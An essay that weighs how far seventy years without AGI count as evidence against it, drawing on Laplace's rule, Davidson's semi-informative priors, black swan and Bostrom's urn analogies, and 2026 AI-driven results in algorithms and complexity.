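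Repeated failures to build AGI provide more evidence than a single failure only to the extent that the attempts are independent. If we start out 50 percent confident that AGI is possible, and each attempt would have a 10 percent chance of success if it is, ten independent failures should lower our confidence to about 26 percent. Ten failures of the same approach may provide no more evidence than one. Attempts in 1965 and 1966 were not very independent, since researchers used similar methods on similar computers, and whatever caused one attempt to fail probably caused the other to fail too.

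If biologists find a fossil of an animal midway in form between two living species, that is evidence that the species share an ancestor. The philosopher Elliott Sober has examined whether failing to find one is evidence that they don't. He uses the *law of likelihood*, by which an observation favours whichever of two hypotheses makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Suppose a dig has a 1 percent chance of finding such a fossil if the species share an ancestor and a 0.1 percent chance if they don't. A find then favours common ancestry by ten to one, while an empty dig favours separate ancestry by only 1.009 to one. The empty dig is evidence against common ancestry, but so weak that a biologist could reasonably ignore it.

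In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Matthew Brewer criticises the view that absence of evidence counts only when we strongly expected to find evidence. Scientists who study the distant past also argue from absence when they had little hope of finding anything. This is a good objection to a rule with a threshold, but the formula has no threshold, so a low probability of detection just produces a small change in belief. Brewer proposes instead that an appeal to absence is justified because it helps researchers investigate the auxiliary hypotheses behind it. For AGI, the auxiliary hypothesis is that somebody would have built it by now if anybody could.

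The formula applies to AGI only through the hypothesis that people could ever build it. Let p be the probability someone might have given that hypothesis in 1956, and let d be the probability that people would have built AGI by the end of 2026 if they could. Suppose two people both start with p at 90 percent. One thinks a solution would almost certainly have come within a couple of generations, and puts d at 95 percent. Seventy years of failure should reduce this person's belief to 31 percent. The other thinks AGI needs far more computing power than anyone could afford until recently, and puts d at 5 percent. This person should still be about 89.5 percent confident. The failure they both observed doesn't show which value of d is right.

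### Laplace's rule

We can estimate d without a theory of how to build AGI by treating each year as a trial that either succeeds or fails. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed a rule for such cases. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far.

Applied to AGI, the rule assumes that each year has the same unknown chance q of success, and that at the start every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − q)ⁿ over all these values:

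∫₀¹ (1 − q)ⁿ dq = 1/(n + 1).

The chance of n + 1 failures is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by the chance of n failures, 1/(n + 1), gives the probability that the next year also fails after n failures, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability that it succeeds is therefore 1/(n + 2). After seventy failures, the chance of AGI in the following year is 1 in 72.

But the same rule implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds so quickly. The results also depend on the length of each trial, which is arbitrary. The chance of success within ten years rises to 99 percent if each trial lasts a month and falls to 83 percent if each lasts two years.

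Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* illustrates the mistake with someone who reasons that a new building, having stood for a month, will probably stand for about another month. That person is ignoring what everyone knows about buildings. Laplace's rule similarly leaves out everything we know about research except the number of failures.

### Davidson's model

Davidson wanted to keep the yearly trials but use a more sensible starting point. In his full study, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Once a year this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is by a given year. He adds to the usual definition of AGI a requirement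 that the software cost no more than a human doing the same work.

The most important input is the *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first year of work succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. Davidson sets it at 1/X, where X may be much larger than 2. In effect, the forecaster begins with X imaginary results, of which one is a success and X − 1 are failures. Davidson calls the imaginary success a *virtual success*. After n real failures, the chance that the next year succeeds is

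1 / (X + n).

The chance that all of the first n years fail is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

(X − 1)/X × X/(X + 1) × … × (X + n − 2)/(X + n − 1) = (X − 1)/(X − 1 + n).

If X is 300, AGI has an even chance of arriving within the first 299 years. Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule again.

Davidson chooses a first-trial probability by looking at how often comparable things have happened. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to develop. He lists eleven successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years, and allows for the failures that such a list leaves out. His cautious estimate is a 25 percent chance of AGI in the first hundred years of work, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/300.

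Davidson also considers inventions that transformed work and society. He counts only two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and allows for the faster pace of technology today. This suggests that the first-trial probability should be no higher than about 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year, which suggests a similar figure, though Davidson doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

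If each year counts as one trial, the central value gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given that it had not arrived by the end of 2020. But the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11 percent a year, compared with about 4 percent in a typical field, and computing power was growing even faster. If a trial is instead a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, each year contains more trials, and the central estimate rises to 8 percent. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in computing power, the estimate is 15 percent. Davidson combined these versions, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

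The failures did little to lower these figures. With X at 300, seventy failures reduce the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370, a fall of less than a fifth. Under Laplace's rule, they reduce it from 1/2 to 1/72. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was a good reason to put the chance of AGI by 2036 no higher than about 15 percent, but could not justify a figure below 5 percent. Forecasters who gave 1 percent must either have thought from the outset that AGI would be extremely hard or have had other evidence.

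Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, a forecast that needs much more evidence than seventy years without AGI. For this model with yearly trials to give 1 in 1,000 for a forecast made at the end of 2025, the first-trial probability would have to be about 1 in 7,000. Davidson found it hard to justify a first-trial probability below 1 in 3,000. Bouchard's estimate therefore has to rest on the six unsolved problems, which do not support it either.

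### Do the failures suggest that AGI is impossible?

In Davidson's basic model AGI arrives eventually, however long it takes. To test the claim that it never can, he adds a second hypothesis, under which every trial is certain to fail. Suppose this hypothesis starts with probability w. After n failures its probability is

w / [w + (1 − w)(X − 1)/(X − 1 + n)].

Here are the results after seventy failures:

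| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | Chance of seventy failures if AGI is possible | "Impossible" after starting at 10% | "Impossible" after starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 93% | 11% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 12% | 24% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 16% | 30% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.4% | 89% | 95% |

Within Davidson's range, seventy years of failure raise the probability that AGI is impossible by between 1 and 10 percentage points. If X is 300, raising that probability from 10 to 50 percent would take about 2,400 years of failure. Under Laplace's rule, seventy years are nearly enough to conclude that AGI is impossible.

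The bottom row compares impossibility with a single, very poor rival and adds no further evidence that AGI is impossible. Under Laplace's rule, seventy failures had only a 1 in 71 chance of happening, so almost all of that rule's probability shifts to impossibility, the only other hypothesis listed. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, that AGI is possible but hard, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and start impossibility at 20 percent and the other two at 40 percent each. After seventy failures, Laplace's rule has about 1 percent, impossibility has 38 percent, and "possible but hard" has 61 percent. The failures are strong evidence against AGI being easy, but that is consistent with its being either hard or impossible.

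In the early decades of AI, some researchers predicted human-level machines within a generation, and critics still cite those failed predictions as a reason to doubt that such machines are possible. The missed dates are strong evidence that the forecasters underestimated the problem, but much weaker evidence against anyone who expected the work to take centuries.

In Davidson's own calculations, a first-trial probability of 1/10 would have raised the probability that AGI is impossible from 20 to 67 percent by 2020. He considered this implausible and took it as a strong reason to prefer values below 1/20. This is a questionable way to choose a starting point, because someone who held the optimistic view in 1956 ought to have accepted the pessimistic conclusion in 2020. Davidson's better reason for rejecting high values is that ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first few years, which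 we can know without looking at what happened in AI.

### Objections to the model

The assumption that every year has the same chance of success is unrealistic. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's study, calls it "somewhat dubious". When each year counts as one trial, Davidson's model implies that 1957 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive.

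Davidson replies that more realistic versions give similar forecasts. In one, AGI arrives only when several independent achievements, such as vision, language and planning, are all complete. He chose the inputs so that the chance of success within the first hundred years stayed the same. The chance of AGI by 2036 then rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements, and to 6.9 percent with a hundred. In another version, researchers had to complete the steps one after another. After the first fifty years, its yearly chances were within a factor of about two of the original's.

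The reply is convincing on the narrow point that the shape of the model matters less than its inputs, but it works only because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. Someone who knew that ten hard steps were left in 2020 should have given a lower figure, and someone who knew that only one easy step was left should have given a higher one. The objection also doesn't support the case for impossibility. If success was always unlikely in the early decades, early failures are even less surprising, so they are weaker evidence against AGI.

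The same is true if serious attempts began late. Davidson considers starting the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the human brain's became affordable. That leaves only 26 of the seventy failures. If X is 100 and the initial probability that AGI is impossible is 20 percent, the final probability is 24 percent instead of 30.

If we start the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since then, the almost seven thousand extra years of failure should each count for less than a modern year. A year of work on ancient farm tools was hardly as good an opportunity to invent AGI as a year of modern computer science. When Davidson weighted each year by economic growth, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 came to only about 220 modern years.

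A more serious problem is that the inputs are subjective. The yearly version gives a 1.5 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if the first-trial probability is 1/1000 and 12 percent if it is 1/50, and Davidson admits that reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more. Academic reviewers suggested other comparisons, including immortality, teleportation and turning lead cheaply into gold. Anyone who groups AGI with these will choose a much lower first-trial probability than someone who compares it with powered flight, and the model provides no way to decide which comparison is better.

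Forecasters also have to decide how much each year of failure should lower their estimate. Davidson controls this with the number of virtual successes. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years of work then fail. The yearly chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/1100 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson prefers values between a half and one because he finds the resulting updates reasonable. For first-trial probabilities of 1/300 or less, the choice within that range changes the forecast for 2036 by less than one percentage point.

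The largest omission, a deliberate one, is what researchers have built instead of AGI. The isolated forecaster learns each year only that nobody has built AGI, so a year in which AI systems made no progress counts as one failure, the same as a year in which they learned to prove open conjectures. Davidson said in 2021 that this probably made his near-term forecasts too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. He calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would lower the central estimate for 2036 from 8 percent to 4.6 percent. Much of that fall reflects the shorter time remaining, but the calculation could not account for how much AI improved in those five years.

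Even weak evidence of progress can outweigh the failures. With X at 300, seventy failures are only 1.23 times as likely if AGI is impossible as if it is possible. Any observation that is 1.23 times as likely if AGI is possible as if it is impossible would cancel them. Whether recent progress meets this standard depends on why someone thought AGI was impossible. Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2019 that machines could not master conversation, so the fluency of today's chatbots ought to weaken their case. Someone who always expected machines to do everything except one crucial thing has less reason to reconsider.

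### Forecasts based on observed progress

Forecasters who do take progress into account now reach very different conclusions. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All of the update's contributors think a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that could take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

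The second of these systems is close to what Davidson meant by AGI. After seventy failures, his yearly model with X at 300 gives AGI a 1 in 370 chance of arriving in 2027. Raising that to 35 percent takes evidence about 200 times as likely if AGI will arrive that year as if it won't. Raising it to 65 percent takes evidence nearly 700 times as likely. Measuring trials by computing power would raise the starting probability and so lower these ratios, but they would still be large.

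Evidence of progress can outweigh a long record of absence. Someone who knows only that a harbour has gone seventy years without a bridge should think it unlikely that one will open next year, but should change their mind on seeing a bridge with only one span missing. The dispute over the new forecasts is about whether AI is similarly close to completion.

The group's main evidence was a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that its progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the range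 of uncertainty at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress may accelerate further, as in the growth models Ord describes.

The study changed some forecasts considerably. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines earlier in the year, but one of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, then moved his median date for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Such a large change after a single study is reasonable only if the study is very informative. Outsiders cannot fully check whether it is, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying that it could help competitors. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needs much more concrete evidence.

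Mowshowitz thinks the forecasts have moved in the right direction but that some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Ramez Naam makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which is that benchmarks consist mostly of tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real research is messier. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on how employees use AI. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

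Naam's objection is a good reason to doubt that the superhuman researcher will arrive in 2027, because such a system would have to do research. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AGI will ever arrive, since the same data show that the tasks AI can complete are getting longer, though more slowly than the forecasts assumed.

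## Where the comparison with black swans holds and where it fails

People often cite the black swan to point out that a single success in AI would overturn any record of failure, however long. Europeans had seen only white swans for thousands of years and wrongly concluded that all swans were white. Perhaps people who have seen only limited machines are just as wrong to conclude that every machine will be limited. The comparison is a sound warning about generalising from a sample, but it can mislead because people have to build machines rather than come across them in nature.

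### The birds and the metaphor

Europeans used the black swan as a figure of speech long before any of them had seen one. The Roman poet Juvenal joked that a faultless wife was as rare as a black swan. The Dutch navigator Willem de Vlamingh reported real ones in Western Australia in January 1697, according to a government website that Norton cites in *Enumerative Induction*. About a century and a half later, the philosopher John Stuart Mill used the birds to show how a generalisation from many cases can fail.

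Mill wrote that "civilized people" had lived on the earth for three thousand years without meeting a black swan. But the sighting of black swans in Australia in 1697 surprised only outsiders, since Aboriginal Australians had lived alongside the birds for far longer than three thousand years.

The phrase has since acquired a second meaning. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) defines a Black Swan as an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme effect, and that people afterwards explain as if they could have predicted it. His examples include the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet. In a footnote in a later printing of the prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, he warns readers not to confuse this with the philosophers' problem of whether an exception is possible. He is interested in how much rare events matter and how badly people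 predict them.

AGI is a poor example of a Black Swan in Taleb's sense, because companies have announced that they are trying to build it and forecasters publish dates for its arrival. Taleb adds in a footnote that when a highly expected event does not happen, that is also a Black Swan. By that standard, if AGI still doesn't exist in 2040, that would be a Black Swan for people who now expect it in 2027. The argument that nobody should rule out machines because they haven't been built yet relies on the older, logical example, in which seeing only white swans doesn't prove that all swans are white.

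### Partial samples

The Europeans' mistake was to generalize from places where every swan was white. However many more swans they had looked at there, they would have learned nothing about those in Australia. A random sample of the world's swans would have been informative. If 1 percent of all swans were black, the chance that 500 picked at random would all be white would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, so 500 white birds would be strong evidence that fewer than 1 percent were black.

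Mill thought that inferences from a sample depend on the uniformity of nature. In *The Order of Nature* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued instead that the theory of probability explains these inferences, and in that theory how people collect a sample matters as well as its size.

Physicists made a similar mistake with much better data. By the 1950s every known law of fundamental physics treated left and right alike, and physicists strongly expected any new law to do the same. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang then noticed that nobody had checked this for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Chien-Shiung Wu's experiments on radioactive cobalt soon showed that the weak force treats left and right differently.

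Today's AI systems may be an equally partial sample. Nearly all the leading ones are neural networks that run on digital chips and were trained on large datasets within a company's budget. If only a different kind of design can produce AGI, no number of failures with this kind would reveal that. A sample can also be partial because it covers only small cases. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

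A partial sample doesn't make every exception equally likely. Mill asked whether the discovery of black swans meant there might also be men whose heads grow beneath their shoulders, as the Roman writer Pliny had reported. He thought most people would say no, and rightly, because a bird's colour is more likely to vary than the position of a man's head.

The risk of denying that AGI is possible depends on whether general intelligence is more like a bird's colour, which varies widely, or the position of its head, which doesn't. The abilities of AI systems have varied a great deal so far. GPT-2 could not hold a long conversation in 2019, but its successors can. General intelligence therefore looks more like colour, though the abilities that are still missing may be harder to produce.

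### Systems that outsiders have not seen

The comparison works best for systems that already exist but that few people know about. In 1696 people in Western Australia regularly saw black swans on their rivers, while people in Amsterdam did not know the birds existed. A laboratory's staff may likewise be the only people who know about an unreleased model. Taleb makes the same point about the events he calls Black Swans, noting that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were one for the victims but not for the people who planned them.

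In December 2026 the *Joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic on recent advances in cryptography* revealed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government, but they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Anyone who had studied only the released models and concluded that no existing AI system could find such weaknesses would have made the same mistake as the Europeans who had seen only white swans and concluded that all swans were white.

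Even a released model may have capabilities the public cannot see. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model, but that only trusted testers would at first have access to the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Secrecy is a good reason to doubt that the best public AI system is the best that exists today, but a weak reason to think that a laboratory has had AGI for years. The two companies disclosed their findings within months, and a company with AGI would want to sell it. Finding flaws in cryptography is also specialised work, so a model that can do it may still be unable to do many ordinary jobs.

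### Finding and making

Black swans lived in Australia before any Dutch ship arrived, so the sailors only had to find them. AGI has to be built, and unless somebody has already built it in secret, there is nothing to find. The weaknesses discovered in cryptography are in the underlying mathematics and, as OpenAI and Anthropic put it, "have always existed", but the companies first had to build the models that helped researchers find them.

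Finding that something is possible can be much easier than making it. Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the physicist Ernest Rutherford, in a 1933 speech, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Another physicist, Leo Szilard, read about the speech in a newspaper, then thought of the nuclear chain reaction while on a walk. Building a bomb took far longer, because it needed kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which were so difficult and expensive to make that the American government had to launch the Manhattan Project to get them.

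How much we can infer from never having seen a certain kind of bird depends on where people have looked. For a machine that nobody has built, it depends on what people have tried and how much they have spent. The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator called Difference Engine No. 2 in the late 1840s but could not get the money to build it. London's Science Museum completed the calculating section from his drawings in 1991, and it worked, so the machine had gone unbuilt for more than a century only for lack of money.

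The same reasoning applies to AGI. Companies now spend far more on AI than researchers could in the 1960s, so the early failures are weak evidence about what companies can achieve today. If today's efforts also fail, that will be stronger evidence that AGI is out of reach.

Whether AGI ever exists depends partly on what companies, investors and governments decide, whereas the swans would have been black even if Vlamingh had stayed at home. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, though they appear to be continuing it. If governments banned work on advanced AI and enforced the ban everywhere, the absence of AGI in 2100 would be evidence that the ban had worked, but very little evidence about what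 machines could have done.

Opinions about AGI can affect whether anyone builds it, whereas Europeans' belief that all swans were white had no effect on the color of swans. Investors who believe that AGI is impossible will not fund attempts to build it, which makes its absence more likely to last. A denial can also have the opposite effect. In 1933, Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, which provoked Szilard to look for a way to do it and led him to the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

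### Recognising an example

It is easy to see that a swan is black, but much harder to tell whether a machine is generally intelligent. Huang, Brockman and Hassabis could spend years with the same machines and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they may define it differently.

In 1620 the philosopher Francis Bacon complained, in a passage Norton quotes, that people saved general rules from exceptions "by some frivolous distinction". Europeans could have kept saying that all swans are white by refusing to call the Australian birds swans. Sceptics about AGI do something similar if they stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. But some distinctions are reasonable, since a system that proves difficult theorems but cannot learn an ordinary office job falls short of AGI as most people define it.

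Reported exceptions can also turn out to be false. The ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus cited the crocodile as an exception to the rule that every animal moves its lower jaw, because people then believed that it moved only the upper one. Crocodiles do move their lower jaws. A genuine AGI would refute the claim that AGI cannot exist, but an announcement of one is not enough.

### Searches that found nothing

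The black swan is famous because it turned up, and people tend to forget the things that never did. Bacon described a similar oversight in a story about a man who was shown tablets in a temple, hung there by people who had made vows to the gods and then survived shipwrecks. His companions asked whether he now recognised the gods' power, and he asked in reply where the people were who had made vows and drowned.

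The planet Vulcan never turned up. By 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who had already predicted Neptune's position, had confirmed irregularities in Mercury's orbit and attributed them to an unseen planet or group of asteroids. That year an amateur astronomer reported seeing an object pass in front of the sun, and Le Verrier announced the discovery of a planet he named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades and reported several more sightings, but nobody could confirm them. In 1915 Albert Einstein used general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit without another planet.

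Le Verrier had much better grounds for expecting Vulcan than any European had for expecting black swans, since he had measured an effect that needed a cause and his method had just led to Neptune. Brown and Key (2019) use Vulcan in *You look but do not find* to argue that finding nothing can be good evidence of absence if the method is sound and the search could reasonably have been expected to succeed. A failed search is also better evidence against large objects than small ones. A planet would have been hard to miss, but asteroids up to about six kilometres across may still orbit closer to the sun than Mercury, hidden by the sun's glare.

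Unicorns are a simpler case. The blog post *Absence of Evidence* estimates that explorers would have had a 99 percent chance of finding them by now if they existed.

Perpetual motion machines are a closer comparison for AGI, because people tried to make them rather than find them. Such a machine would do work for ever without a supply of energy. In the twelfth century the Indian mathematician Bhaskara II described a wheel with mercury in its spokes, which he thought would turn for ever because the moving liquid would keep one side heavier. Inventors tried many other designs over the following centuries. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer consider proposals for such machines.

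Nineteenth-century physicists explained why all perpetual motion machines fail. Each time Bhaskara's wheel completes a turn, the mercury in it returns to its starting height, so gravity has added no net energy, while friction has used some up. The laws of thermodynamics rule out every other design too, including those nobody has thought of. No equally well-supported theory rules out AGI, so people cannot dismiss it on the same grounds.

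In 1696 a European could have argued that swans of other colours might live in lands Europeans had not explored. That was a good reason not to be certain that all swans were white, but it applied to green swans as much as to black ones, and nobody has found a green swan. The same argument is a good reply to anyone who is certain that AGI is impossible merely because no machine has achieved it yet. But it gives no reason to expect AGI, since it applies equally to a machine that predicts lottery numbers. Showing that AGI is more likely than such a machine requires other evidence, such as the existence of the human brain or the recent progress of AI systems.

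### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's urn metaphor suits inventions better. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. The colours therefore represent how much good or harm an invention does, rather than whether it breaks a rule, as a black swan does.

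People have not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck. He leaves open whether the urn contains one, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it doesn't. The black swan comparison supports the same kind of caution about ruling out AGI.

The urn comparison partly corrects the confusion between finding and making, because drawing a ball stands for inventing something. It also includes both ordinary and spectacular inventions, so it relies less on a single memorable example. But in its simplest form it makes inventing look too easy, as if every invention were already finished and took the same effort to draw.

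Bostrom suggests several changes to make the metaphor more realistic. The urn should be shaped like a tube, because some technologies have to come before others, and no society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes. Strings should connect some of the balls, so that pulling out one brings others with it. He also imagines a crowd of prospectors reaching in for "gold and glory, and citations", rather than one careful hand.

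The order in which technologies must be invented matters most in the case of AGI. If people can build AGI only after they have invented cheap and powerful chips, researchers in the 1960s could not have built it whatever they tried, so their failure is very weak evidence about whether AGI is possible.

Failed draws can also raise the chance that the next draw produces AGI, even as they lower the chance that AGI is in the urn at all. Suppose there are 100 balls within reach, there is a 50 percent chance that one of them is AGI, and people draw at random without putting any back. After 70 draws without AGI, the chance that it is in the urn has fallen to about 23 percent. But the chance that the next draw produces it has risen from 0.5 percent to almost 0.8 percent, because only 30 balls are left.

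In Davidson's model, by contrast, each failure lowers the estimated chance of success the following year, because the forecaster learns that the task is hard. The model also assumes that researchers never run out of things to try. The urn model fits better if researchers are working through a limited stock of ideas, but nobody knows how large that stock is.

The original urn also leaves little room for choice, because people cannot tell a ball's colour until they have drawn it. Bostrom therefore suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colours, so that people can avoid some and reach for others first. For example, he advises against research on using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear weapons easier to produce. A commenter in a forum discussion of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that the urn implies our situation is more deterministic than it is. That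 criticism is fair to the original urn but weaker against the textured one, because textures let people decide what to draw.

Even with these changes, the urn does not help people who disagree about whether a machine is generally intelligent, because they would also disagree about whether anyone had drawn the AGI ball. The urn also cannot show that AGI is possible. It contains only possible inventions, so people who tried to build a perpetual motion machine were reaching for a ball that was not there. We cannot tell from the metaphor whether people trying to build AGI are doing the same.

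## What failed searches and failed tests have turned out to show

Nobody can check whether AGI is in Bostrom's urn, but people can sometimes establish whether an algorithm, a step-by-step method of calculation, exists. Algorithms have to be devised, as machines do, but a mathematical proof can show that no algorithm of a certain kind exists. In 2026 AI systems ended several searches for algorithms that had gone on for decades without success. They found the algorithm in some cases and proved in others that there was none, so it is now possible to check whether the decades of failure were a good guide to whether an algorithm existed.

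### Multiplication and the Fourier transform

The method that children learn for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Around 1956 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do substantially better. He felt that if there was a shortcut, somebody would have found it in the thousands of years people had been multiplying. The Conversation's *We've found a quicker way to multiply really big numbers* calls this reasoning a superb example of the argument from ignorance.

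In 1960 a 23-year-old student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a shortcut. Take the two-digit numbers 10a + b and 10c + d. Their product is

100ac + 10(ad + bc) + bd,

which seems to require four multiplications. But

ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd,

so three are enough, namely ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d). A computer can use the same trick on longer numbers by cutting each one in half, then cutting the halves, and so on. Doubling the number of digits then triples the work instead of quadrupling it, and a pair of thousand-digit numbers needs about 17 times fewer multiplications.

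Kolmogorov had overestimated how likely it was that someone would already have found a faster way to multiply. Before computers, hardly anybody needed to multiply numbers with hundreds of digits, and with short numbers the faster method's extra additions cancel most of the work it saves. People had therefore done very little searching for such a method in thousands of years of arithmetic.

In 1971 the mathematicians Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that about n log n steps are enough to multiply n-digit numbers, and that no method can use fewer. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven confirmed in 2019 that n log n steps are enough. But in October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes slightly fewer. A summary collected in *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this probably the most shocking of the hundreds of results that the company released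 the same day.

The same release contained a faster Fourier transform. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a recorded sound, into its component frequencies. It turns n measurements into the strengths of n frequencies. Each strength depends on all the measurements, so the direct method takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, reuses intermediate results and takes about n log n steps. For a million measurements, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

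For six decades nobody found a method that took fewer than about n log n steps, although digital audio, medical scanners and radar all depend on the calculation. Aaronson (2026), on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, gives the new running time as about n (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's", which would save less than one part in a trillion for a million measurements. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI went much further in November, with a method that takes about n√(log n) steps and a proof that no linear circuit, the standard type of method, can do better. Ignoring constant factors, that would cut the steps for a million measurements from 20 million to about 4.5 million.

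Sixty years without a faster Fourier transform turned out to be misleading evidence. It had looked much better than Kolmogorov's evidence because thousands of specialists knew the problem and had good reasons to care about it.

### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices gives a third of the same size, and each of its n² entries is a sum of n products, so the textbook method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Using his method repeatedly on larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later researchers reduced it to about 2.37.

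The matrix multiplication exponent cannot be lower than 2, because a computer has to produce n² entries. IFLScience reported that most experts expected it to reach 2 eventually. However, Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that the method behind decades of improvements had reached its limit. That limit applied only to the one method, so others might still do better. In October 2026 OpenAI's model reached an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, by what Aaronson describes as a completely different approach.

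On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no algorithm for multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* outlines the proof, which considers networks that sort a list and then compare neighbouring items for repeats. An exponent below 9/4 would give identities for compressing many such networks into one that is impossibly small. The result covers every exact method that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, including methods nobody has thought of, but not methods that give approximate answers. Kasanmascheff also mentions a claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2. The proof checker Lean has verified the main claim of OpenAI's proof, which contradicts Sun's.

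For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors, the textbook method takes a trillion steps, an exponent of 2.37 takes about 3 billion, 9/4 takes a billion, and 2 would take 100 million. Someone who looked at the long search in 2025 might have inferred, correctly, that an exponent of 2 was out of reach or, incorrectly, that nothing much better than 2.37 existed. Nobody could tell from the failures where between those numbers the limit lay. The experts who expected 2 had, if anything, given the failures too little weight. Aaronson was more surprised that a limit above 2 could be proved at all than that its value was 9/4.

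### Problems whose answers are easy to check

A Sudoku may take hours to solve, but a completed one takes seconds to check. Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, and NP is the class of those for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. The P versus NP question, which dates from 1971, is whether the two classes are the same.

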